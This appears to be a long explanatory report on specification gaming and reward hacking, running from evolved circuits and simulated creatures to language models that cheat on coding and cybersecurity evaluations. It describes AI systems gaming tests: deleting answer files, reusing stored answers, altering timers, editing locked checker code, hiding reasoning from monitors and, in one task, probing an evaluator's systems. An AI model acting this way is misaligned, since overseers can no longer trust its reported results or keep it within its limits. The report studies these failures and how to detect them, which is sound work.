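The first such device, in their view, was an "ear" that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of iron salt solution and passed a limited current between them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it was weak. When the device responded as he wanted, Pask gave it more current, which allowed more growth. In about half a day, it grew a structure that could tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. Pask had not specified a part for detecting sound,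 but the threads happened to be sensitive to vibration, and the extra current favoured growth that used this sensitivity.

Bird and Layzell conclude that a device can build new sensors only if it exists in the physical world and its parts have no fixed roles and respond to many kinds of influence. They think reproducing this process in simulation is practically impossible, because a programmer has to decide in advance which influences exist and how each one affects the parts.

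They are right about their own experiment, since no one simulating ten transistors would have included the radio emissions of a computer across the room. But "practically impossible" seems too strong as a general rule. Although a simulation contains only the influences its programmers modelled, evolution can often use those influences in ways the programmers did not foresee, as many exploits of simulated physics show.

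The comparison with Pask's ear also overstates what the radio achieved. Pask rewarded his device for distinguishing sounds, so its sensitivity provided information he wanted. Layzell's experiment rewarded circuits for the signal itself, whatever its source. The circuits had an aerial and an amplifier, which are the beginnings of a sensor, but they were not rewarded for detecting anything. An engineer who wanted a new sensor would have to reward useful detection and then check that the signal the device relied on would be present wherever it was used.

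Other researchers have since tried to use this freedom deliberately. *Evolution in Materio* describes a tone detector, loosely based on Thompson's, that was evolved in a physical material instead of a chip. It distinguished 100 Hz from 5 kHz, though not every attempt succeeded.

### Freedom and reliability

The freedom that produced these fragile circuits also had advantages. Thompson's 32 cells probably used much less of the chip than a human design for the same task, though he admitted that a genius designer might prove him wrong. Human designers keep circuits manageable by dividing them into parts and strictly limiting how the parts affect one another. The search had no such limits, so it could use effects that a designer would suppress.

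Thompson hoped to keep most of this efficiency and remove the fragility. He planned to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. A circuit would need to work on all of them to score well. The tests could run on all the chips at once, so they would not slow the search. The NASA team similarly scored each antenna on slightly altered copies.

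Layzell agreed that this was the only practical way to evolve reproducible circuits without restricting their design, but he worried that it would rule out too many useful physical effects. His concern makes sense for research into what evolution can do with silicon, but it is much less persuasive for a product, because a manufacturer can't use an effect that exists on only one chip. Effects common to all chips would still be available.

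He also found that removing any one of the eight transistors in a later NOT gate stopped the best circuit from working, but each time some other member of the population still scored above 75% of the maximum. Thompson had seen much the same thing when he moved his tone detector. As an alternative, a manufacturer could therefore supply a whole population of designs and let each device use the one that suits it best, although it would have to test every device to find that design.

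Work of Thompson's kind largely stopped when the manufacturer discontinued his model of FPGA, because the meaning of later chips' configuration bits was secret. Whitley and colleagues returned to it after other engineers had worked out the format for a newer chip. They loaded one hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model and measured frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of almost 6%. Hand-designed circuits can therefore also behave differently from chip to chip. Human designers know about these differences and add parts to compensate, but a search on a single chip does not select for such compensation.

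Even a partial understanding of an evolved circuit can also help. Jason Lohn, of the NASA antenna team, told Salon that some engineers will accept a black box if it works, while others need to know what is inside. Nobody has fully explained how Thompson's tone detector measures time, but tests showed that it returns to the same fixed state whenever its input goes high. Errors are therefore unlikely to build up from one cycle to the next, which is good evidence that the circuit would keep working for much longer than the five seconds of each test.

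## Evolved programs and creatures that exploited simulators and tests

Unlike the Sussex circuits, which exploited their physical surroundings, designs scored in software have exploited programmers' mistakes. Evolved creatures have drawn energy from errors in simulated physics, and an evolved program has passed its tests by deleting the file of correct answers. Search systems built on language models now find the same kinds of mistakes.

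### Where the stories come from

Researchers used to pass these stories on by word of mouth. When a search exploited a bug, they fixed it, reran the search and published only the final experiment. To collect the stories, Lehman and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists for digital evolution, the study of evolution run inside computers. They chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and made the people who had submitted them co-authors. The collection first appeared in 2018, and the journal *Artificial Life* published it in May 2020, with 53 authors.

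The main safeguard is that most accounts come from people who ran the experiments. This seems to matter, because the collection overstates how fragile the circuit in Thompson's tone detector was, and Thompson was not a contributor. In the sequel by Dharna and colleagues, 16 of the 26 anecdotes are new first-hand accounts, and the rest come from interviews and publications. The cases in both collections were chosen for being striking, so they can't show how often searches fail in this way.

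### Creatures that fell over instead of walking

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. The search shaped each creature's body together with the network that controlled its joints. Sims (1994), in *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition*, mentions a version that selected creatures for particular behaviours, such as swimming and walking.

To evolve movement on land, Sims scored each creature on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movements. According to Lehman and colleagues, he instead got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further.

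When a 10-metre pole topples, its centre moves 5 metres sideways, an average of 0.5 metres per second over ten seconds. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much. Lengthening a block takes a single mutation, while walking requires several joints that push at the right moments, so the search could improve falling much more easily.

Anyone who watched the creatures move could see the fault. Sims fixed it by giving each creature time to fall before scoring began. His website, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, includes a video of outtakes in which creatures found unexpected ways to cheat.

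Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, using a different simulator. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced jumpers about 15 cm tall that got about 7 cm off the ground, as well as tall towers that scored well by standing still.

Krcah then scored creatures by the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some scores rose nearly tenfold. When he watched those creatures, he saw that each was a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. Each kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

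A pole that turns upside down raises its foot by roughly its own length, so the new score still rewarded tallness. Krcah could have scored how far the centre of gravity rose above its starting point. That would have ruled out the tower and the pole, but a creature could have raised its score by starting flat on the ground and standing up.

### Energy from nowhere

Sims's creatures also exploited the simulated physics. A simulator advances time in small steps, and his first one used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. This works well for slow movements, but the errors build up for fast ones. For a block bouncing on a spring, each step multiplies the block's energy by:

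1 + (ω × Δt)²

Here ω is how fast the block oscillates, in radians per second, and Δt is the length of a step in seconds. If ω × Δt is 0.01, a hundred steps add about 1% to the block's energy. If the block oscillates ten times as fast, a hundred steps multiply its energy by 2.7.

Some swimming creatures evolved small body parts that twitched rapidly. The twitching produced false energy, which drove the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds. Jumping creatures exploited a bug in the collision code that threw them into the air when the corners of two body parts touched in a certain way. Sims corrected both faults. His published simulator estimates its own error and shortens the time step when necessary, and the creatures then evolved movements that obeyed its physics.

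Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that these were more stable. As a result, the search produced robots with only a few cells. During a long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed them back up, and the repeated sinking and pushing made the robots vibrate across the ground.

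The simulator's accuracy depended on the number of cells, which the search controlled. Cheney's team raised the minimum robot size, adjusted the time step calculation and increased the damping where a robot touched the ground.

### Programs that passed without working

GenProg repairs faulty computer programs by evolving changes to their code. It scores each changed program by the number of tests the program passes. When MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

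The tests checked only one of the two requirements of sorting. Given 3, 1 and 2, a correct program returns the same three numbers in ascending order. A test that checks only the order, or only the order and the length, would also accept 1, 1, 1. To reject that output, the test has to compare the output numbers with the input numbers.

In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly achieved perfect scores, but when the researchers inspected them, they were clearly still broken. One program had deleted the text files, and the scoring code gave full marks when the files were missing.

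The empty list satisfied the test as written. Deleting the answers was evaluation tampering, like the chair firm's forged score, and it affected the whole population. Once every program has a perfect score, the search can't use scores to select which ones to keep.

A third project limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, using almost none. A limit on elapsed time would have caught them. In all these projects, the researchers changed the scoring or prohibited certain behaviour, and GenProg eventually produced working repairs.

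### Organisms that stopped copying during the test

Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. An organism that performed certain computing tasks could run its code faster, and so copy itself faster. Ofria wanted to know how organisms coped with frequent mutations, so he tried to prevent any improvement in copying speed. After each mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

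Copying speeds stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs and that the surviving organisms stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they seemed harmless in the test but copied quickly everywhere else.

Ofria changed the test to use the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but copying speeds continued to rise because some organisms now performed the tasks only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

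This was enough because the system tested an organism only when it mutated. An organism that passed by luck kept its advantage, and so did its descendants until a new mutation triggered another test. Ofria finally fixed this by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

As with H59, this required no intention to deceive. Ofria's system deleted mutants that copied quickly when they received the test inputs, so the fast copiers that remained were ones that slowed down on those inputs.

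### A move too far away to store

In 1997, students in an AI class taught by Risto Miikkulainen at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, could choose squares that were extremely far away, and it evolved to open with such a move, which won many games.

The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. Storing a board a million squares on each side takes a trillion entries, far more than a computer of that time could hold.

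The move was legal because the board was unlimited. Whether it counts as gaming depends on the purpose, as with Eurisko's lifeboat. It was a good way to win the competition, but it was not evidence of how well the network played.

Several other cases in the collection also depended on a fault in the software or the test data:

| Task | What evolved | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Stop an aircraft landing on a carrier, with little stress on the plane, cable or pilot | A braking force too large for the computer to store, which it sometimes recorded as zero | Robert Feldt became suspicious because nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once |
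| Find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms | All the atoms at the same point in space | The physicists corrected their model, the search found another flaw, and they ended the collaboration |
| Learn which objects are food and which are poison | Networks that took turns eating and not eating, because food and poison always alternated | The researchers randomised the order |
| Score points in the Atari game Q*bert | Moves that kept the game from advancing while points accumulated | The record rose from about 24,000 points to nearly a million, through a bug unknown even to the game's developers |

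Dharna and colleagues describe designers who, like the carbon physicists, fixed one flaw and immediately met another. The designers' agents learned by trial and error to fight battles in the computer game StarCraft II, and earned rewards for damaging enemy shields. Because the shields grew back, the agents let them recover and damaged them again. After the designers fixed this, the agents broke the simulator.

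### AlphaEvolve and weak verifiers

In most of these searches, the changes to each design were random, but in AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, a language model writes them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes applying it to 67 mathematical problems. The designs are computer programs, and the user supplies the evaluator that scores them. Usually each program was itself a search method that had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it could, and it received that object's score.

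AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of the problems and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). It did worse on the other eight.

Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the setup instead of solving the problem. These faults included "leaky" verifiers, which checked a requirement only approximately, and unreliable answers from cheap language models.

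One kind of leak arises when a function has to be positive everywhere but the verifier checks only some of its values. Suppose it checks at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at each of these points, so it passes, but halfway between them it falls to −1. A finer grid would catch this function but miss one that oscillates faster. A more reliable solution is to allow only functions made of flat steps, because the verifier can then check every step. Earlier researchers did this in a search on one of the 67 problems.

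Verifiers that are too strict can also slow a search. In one task, Georgiev and colleagues wanted to arrange cylinders so that they all touched one another. Counting the pairs that touched would have given no credit for near misses, so they used a score based on distances, and the search went faster. Thompson's tone detector had needed partial credit for the same reason. However, a score that rewards near misses can also reward candidates that will never become solutions.

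One answer is to score generously during the search and check strictly afterwards. The team used another AI system, Deep Think, to derive a formula for the size of some constructions, then compared it with sizes they had already computed. In one case, a third system, AlphaProof, turned the argument into a proof that a computer could check line by line. A weak verifier can waste time during the search without making such a proof wrong.

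*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, describes such exploits as a frequent failure. One user reported that the system had created a new type of list and redefined its length. When an evaluator checks the length of such a list, the evolved code can return any number.

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a safer arrangement for a problem about circles. The evolved code only proposes positions for the centres. A fixed harness, the code that runs and scores each candidate, rejects malformed answers and calculates the radius itself.

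AlphaEvolve's developers also listed common exploits in a prompt for an AI reviewer that examines each experiment before the search begins. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that the reviewer was good at spotting them, but that exploits still commonly appeared during the search.

### The AI CUDA Engineer's false speed-ups

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write faster kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. Sakana reported that some of these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the versions in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks.

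The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found that they exploited the scoring code's use of memory. Sakana confirmed that this had let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's statement that it had found other exploits and had since strengthened the harness.

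KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks widely used to test such systems, had a bug that could let a kernel pass without doing any work. *Kevin* (2025) explains that the harness ran the standard version of a calculation immediately before the new kernel, which could then receive the same block of memory for its output, with the correct answer still in it. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that did nothing among the common exploits. Such a kernel finishes very quickly, so it appears to be a huge improvement. *Kevin* reports that running the new kernel first fixed the bug.

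Sakana's researchers published a fuller correction that September, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They tested their revised system on 200 KernelBench tasks and recorded an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded tasks with known flaws. Some false speed-ups had reached 50 to 120 times. If the average is an ordinary mean, a single false 100-fold speed-up among 200 tasks adds about 0.5 to it, about as much as the 0.49 improvement that remained after the exclusions.

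Some of the flawed tasks had correct outputs so small that rounding errors could exceed them. If every correct value is smaller than the error the test allows, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. Lange and colleagues built new tests that vary the starting values and input sizes and measure running time in several ways. On these tests, their best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's when a network was producing outputs, with smaller gains for the calculations used in training. These gains are still useful, since each kernel cost about $5 in language model fees. But some kernels lost much of their advantage on input sizes the search had not used.

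Exploits like these also occur outside evolutionary search. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a system trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The system recorded an 18-fold speed-up without making the calculation any faster, because it moved work into extra queues on the graphics chip, which distorted the timing.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) gives what the collections of anecdotes cannot, a rate. Its checks rejected 589 kernels written by AI agents, 14.5% of all submissions:

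| Exploit | Kernels | How it raised the score |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 259 | Calculated with less precise numbers, then converted the result back |
| Altered timer | 134 | Replaced functions that measured the running time |
| Hidden work | 100 | Moved work to a queue that the timer did not record |
| Stored answers | 67 | Saved results during the correctness check and reused them during timing |
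| Other | 29 | Various methods |

Lower precision is the mildest of these exploits, because engineers often choose it deliberately and the answers are still nearly right. Excluding it, the rate is about 8%. This includes only the exploits that the checks detected, so the true rate may be higher.

### When a false score takes over the search

One false score can also distort the rest of an evolutionary search. Suppose a population has 99 kernels with real speed-ups of 1.5 and one with a false speed-up of 100, and the search picks parents in proportion to their scores. It will pick the false one about 40% of the time.

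*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system that tries to prevent this. After a program passes its evaluation, a separate AI agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. If the agent flags a program as an exploit, Vesper does not use it as a parent. The agent may miss some exploits, and the search will then favour those. Language models that Lange and colleagues tuned to find ordinary errors in kernels were right between 73% and 82% of the time.

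*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes an exploit that a simple length check can prevent. A language model stores information about the text it has read in a memory called the KV cache. The researchers evolved programs to decide which entries to keep when the cache has to shrink. Two of four early runs scored 95.6, the same as a model with its full cache. Their programs had left out the step that cut the list of entries to the permitted size, and the evaluator had not checked the list's length. The researchers added the check, restored the missing step and tested both programs again.

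In a later run, a program from iteration 1264 changed code that was supposed to be locked. The researchers rejected it and instead reported a program from iteration 1073 that the search had discarded.

OpenEvolve, the software they used, marks which parts of a program may change but did not enforce those marks when the language model submitted edits. Its default prompt asked for improvements without mentioning the marks. Telling the model to respect them would probably help, but the Darwin Gödel Machine removed its checker's markers despite being told to leave them alone. It would be safer for the software to compare the locked code before and after each edit and reject the program if that code has changed.

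## What the cases support as an argument about stating objectives

Each exploit so far had its own cause, such as a missing length check or a rounding rule for ships' crews, and most had a simple fix. Writers on AI risk have used some of these stories to support the much more general claim that automated search will keep finding unintended solutions, and more of them as it improves.

### How the stories reached writing on AI risk

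In his 1986 book on nanotechnology, *Engines of Creation*, Drexler presented Eurisko as an achievement. In the passage, which Munn and colleagues quote, he recounts the two tournament wins but doesn't mention loopholes. The passage comes from a chapter called "Thinking Machines", which Drexler placed in the part of the book about what would become possible, before the part about dangers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since around 2000, asked in his 2008 essay "Recursion, Magic" why Eurisko had not kept improving faster and faster, given that it could improve its own heuristics. He argued that it lacked the abstract insight that lets people skip most of a search. He used an imaginary machine, not Eurisko, to make his point about objectives. In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), a device restarts time until a stated outcome occurs. Its owner asks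 for his mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and an explosion throws her out of it.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists Eurisko in a table of game-playing programs, but uses the Sussex circuits to show that a search can meet a formal criterion in a way its user never intended. Bostrom was answering the suggestion that AI would be safe if it only searched for plans and left people to carry them out. His version of the radio story, like Hackaday's, leaves out the ten successful runs.

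In 2018 Victoria Krakovna combined several lists of examples into one, which made them much easier to cite as evidence of a general problem. Her post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, limits the list to behaviour that is clearly a hack and excludes solutions that are merely poor, so ST5-3-10 does not belong on it.

So the stories began as evidence of what machines could do and only later became warnings about objectives. None of these writers set out the argument in quite the following form, but it is a fair summary of what the examples are supposed to support:

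1. A search keeps or discards candidates only by their scores.
2. The score leaves out part of what people want.
3. Some high-scoring designs fail at the part left out.
4. A stronger or freer search is more likely to reach those designs.

If all four are true, people should expect unintended solutions, and more of them as search improves.

### Selection by score alone

The antenna case supports the first premise most clearly. The team knew that NASA wanted extra gain at wide angles, but this had no effect on the search because the formula didn't include that preference. Eurisko is weaker evidence because Lenat removed heuristics he disliked, so some of the judgement came from him rather than from the score.

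The premise is close to a definition of this kind of search, but it doesn't cover how candidates are proposed. Random mutation proposes a chair that tips over as readily as one that stands. A language model has learned from a great deal of human work, so most of the code it proposes resembles what a programmer would write. This makes strange candidates rarer but doesn't change what happens to one that scores well.

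### Goodhart's law

The second premise is usually linked to Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities use it for control. The best-known version is later and broader: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Longterm Wiki, a reference site, describes specification gaming as an instance of the law.

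Two things can go wrong. The first is that the winning chair may owe part of its score to luck. Suppose each score is the chair's true quality plus an independent random error, and that both follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. On average, only half of the winner's lead over a typical chair is real. If the error's standard deviation is twice that of quality, only a fifth is real. The winner is still probably better than a typical chair, so the firm will be disappointed but not harmed.

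The other is more serious, because the link between the measure and the goal breaks. A light chair that holds 120 kg is usually a good one if a person designed it, because the designer also made sure it would stand up. The score doesn't include this requirement, so a search that tries chairs no designer would draw can produce a high-scoring chair that falls over.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of models that researchers trained to identify pneumonia in chest scans. The models learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

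The popular wording of the law is too strong. The antenna team targeted simulated gain, and the chamber tests showed that it remained a good measure of real-world gain. The formula for TDRS-C left out the limit on sideways gain, but the winning antenna still met that limit because physics tied sideways gain to forward gain. Almost every score leaves something out, so the second premise is very secure. But an omission does damage only when a design can score well while doing badly on what the score leaves out.

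### Designs that score well and fail

One example is enough to support the third premise, and there are dozens. Sims's falling towers and the sorting program that returned an empty list are two of the best, because their designers clearly wanted something else. Eurisko's drop tanks are a slightly weaker example, since the fleet's owner was happy with them.

The orbit change doesn't support this premise, because NASA added the zenith requirement only after the search.

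### Stronger and freer search

A simple calculation supports part of the fourth premise. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 exploits a bug, and the exploit outscores every honest design:

| Candidates tried | Chance of meeting the exploit at least once |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% |

A search that tries more candidates is therefore more likely to end with the exploit, even though nothing else about it has changed.

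The calculation assumes that an exploit exists and that the search can reach it. The TDRS-C search was very large, yet its winner performed largely as predicted when the engineers built it. If the evaluator has no fault that an antenna design can exploit, searching more designs does no harm.

The cases support the "freer" half of the premise better than the other half. Layzell's circuits came to rely on nearby equipment, and H59 falsified Eurisko's records. NASA's program could do neither, because it could only turn and add wire.

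A stronger search also gets better at finding the intended solution. Sims's creatures fell over because falling was much easier to evolve than walking. A search good enough to find a fast walk early might never have settled on tall bodies that toppled. The premise therefore depends on whether search improves faster at finding intended solutions or at finding exploits, and the old cases can't settle that.

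### Are the stories just the funny ones?

Lehman and colleagues collected stories that had surprised researchers, and nobody sent them reports of the thousands of searches that produced a slightly better aircraft part. A critic can reasonably say that we can't use the stories to estimate how often searches meet their objectives in unexpected ways.

This objection does not affect the third premise, since an example can be funny and still be valid. It does count against the conclusion, because "should be expected" is a claim about how often failures happen. Supporting that claim requires counting failures in a set of runs that were not chosen for being strange.

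People have now counted how often language models cheat, but the results vary enormously. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits of cybersecurity tests. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs, another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs, and Kouremetis's own audit found it in 37.1% of passes. These figures don't contradict one another, because the audits covered different models and used different denominators, but none of them could serve as a general rate of cheating. Evaluators also tend to pick tasks where cheating is possible, which is a milder form of the selection that affects the anecdotes.

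### Didn't people notice and fix the failures?

In most of the historical cases, someone noticed the problem quickly and a small change fixed it, so one could view unintended solutions as a normal part of debugging.

That is a good description of many cases, but it has its own bias, because a failure that nobody noticed can't appear in a collection. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives rare evidence of how much detection can miss. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, looked for cheating in one set of runs by reading those with suspiciously high scores and by having a language model flag suspicious behaviour. Two cases were found by both methods, two only by the language model, and one only through its high score.

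Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many animals they have not seen. One method found three cases and the other found four, including two found by both, so the usual estimate of the total is 3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6. The methods found five distinct cases between them, which would leave one undiscovered. This estimate is unreliable because the numbers are tiny and because it assumes that the two methods miss cases independently, when both could easily miss a subtle exploit with a modest score.

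Fixes can also make later failures harder to see. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, training favours both honest behaviour and cheating that the monitor can't detect. METR therefore prefers to repair the scoring code rather than penalise the model. Rogero cites an OpenAI experiment in which models under this kind of pressure disguised their written reasoning and kept cheating.

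Fixing the environment does not always solve the problem either. Ofria needed three attempts to stop his digital organisms from copying themselves faster, and the physicists who searched for carbon structures gave up.

### People exploit rules too

Meeting a stated objective in an unintended way may not be specific to machines, because people do it too. Krakovna and colleagues mention a student who copies another's homework to get a good mark. Human players at the 1981 tournament were already buying single weapons to absorb damage, and one had brought a fleet much like Eurisko's.

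This is an odd objection, because it supports the premises. It suggests that the trouble comes from the rules and would affect anyone who tried hard enough to score well under them. But it rightly challenges the idea that exploits are a sign of something alien in the machine.

People do seem to hold back from cheating more than current models do. METR paid people to attempt its tasks, and paid more for better scores, yet it knows of only one person who cheated the way models do. METR points out that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that a few did this.

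Other people also restrain human players. In the discussion that Munn and colleagues record, one player wonders whether the publisher would have barred a human who won two years running. A player who expected that might have been more careful about winning in an annoying way. A search has no reputation to protect, so it will avoid such wins only if someone adds a penalty for them to the score.

### The antenna worked

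NASA's evolved antennas worked on both ST5 and LADEE. Someone who looked only at that record could conclude that automated search is quite trustworthy.

The argument allows for successes, so the antennas don't refute it. They do show the value of testing the finished object.

That kind of test is hard to copy elsewhere. Engineers can put an antenna in a chamber and measure nearly everything they care about in a few days. No comparable test exists for a large software system that has to stay secure for years, or for a research result that might be wrong in a way nobody has thought of. The antenna is therefore good evidence about objects that people can test thoroughly, but rather poor evidence about anything else.

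### Modern models know what people mean

The most interesting objection is that the old programs failed because they lacked background knowledge. A current language model can explain what a chair is for, so it should be able to supply the requirements its user forgot to write down.

Anyone who asks a current model for a function that sorts a list will almost certainly get one that keeps the items, even if the request doesn't mention them. But models sometimes cheat even when they can tell that the user would object. METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast kernel. Its code searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated, and returned that. The code also disabled part of the timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

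Training helps to explain this. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, so it is also a search that selects on the score. Understanding what the user meant helps a model to please the user, but it can also help the model to predict what the grader will check. Rogero describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 strongly favoured the grader's preferences when they conflicted with human instructions, and did so increasingly as training went on.

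Models sometimes cheat unknowingly, though. On some of METR's tasks, o3 consistently said that its exploits were what the user wanted. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a 2026 report from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that models described their attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time, and suggests that some had misunderstood the rules.

The wording of the task matters too. *EvilGenie* (2025), which tested for cheating on programming problems, found far more cheating on ambiguous problems than on clear ones. Only nine of its 154 problems were ambiguous, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

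### How often models cheat

METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad collection of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies about 30%. On one of those tasks it cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3's access to the whole scoring function on RE-Bench may have contributed to the higher rate. The Darwin Gödel Machine also gamed its checks more often when it could see them. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder, which could have increased cheating too.

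AISI had a language model review five models' attempts at cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the model had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated network, attacking only the systems the rules allowed. AISI counted any attempt to go outside those limits, successful or not. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports each model's rate, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these as minimum figures because its reviewer could miss cases.

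One AISI task was impossible because of a configuration error. The model kept trying, and at one point ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Rogero collects some much higher figures. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode test. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of software repairs, and judged that Claude had looked up a known solution in 63% of the successful ones. That last figure includes behaviour many users wouldn't mind, since they may be delighted to get an existing fix for a broken program. But an existing fix doesn't show an evaluator whether the model could have worked one out itself.

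### Does it help to tell them not to?

METR's tests of o3 suggest that the trouble is not only an unwritten requirement, because writing it down helped little if at all. The task was to speed up a training script, with 20 runs for each wording of the prompt. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat." The figure fell to 70% with a request not to reward hack, and also with a request to take no shortcuts because the work would support research on Alzheimer's disease. It rose to 95% with a request to use only methods the designer probably intended. With 20 runs, the gap between 80% and 70% is two runs, so METR reasonably treats the effect as negligible.

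Later tests found larger effects. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited each of the 1,518 runs. The strictest prompt listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. *Reward Hacking*, a guide to Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for tasks that nobody can complete honestly, so any apparent success has to be an exploit.

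| Test | Model | Cheating without an instruction | With an instruction not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, one research task | o3 | 80% | 70% to 95% |
| Impossible coding tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
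| Kouremetis, cybersecurity tasks | 22 models | 33.0% | 8.5% |

Instructions now seem to help a good deal, though the tests differ too much to show a clear trend. But four of the 22 models in Kouremetis's study cheated more under the strict prompt, as Opus 4.6 did on the computer-use tasks. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the software that ran the test.

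A prompt that lists forbidden methods is a longer specification. It works best against exploits its author already knows about. Amending the fleet game's rules every year had the same limitation.

### Do stronger models cheat more?

The fourth premise predicts that more capable models should cheat more, and the evidence is mixed. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same setup. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests, which takes more skill than deleting a file of answers. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, though in each study one developer's models were an exception. AISI found no clear trend across the five models it tested, and *EvilGenie* found none over time.

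*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse. It gave coding agents a description of a program and visible tests that checked its features one at a time, then ran hidden tests that used the same features in combination. It measured gaming by the gap between the two pass rates. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models.

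This measure doesn't separate writing to the tests from lack of skill, since either can make a program fail when its features are combined. Smaller models make more ordinary mistakes, so lack of skill probably explains some of their larger gap.

Some of the newest models cheat very little. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios, and had results for 20 models by December 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic models. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models available, so more capable models don't necessarily cheat more. The large differences between developers suggest that training matters more than capability, as AISI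 also concluded.

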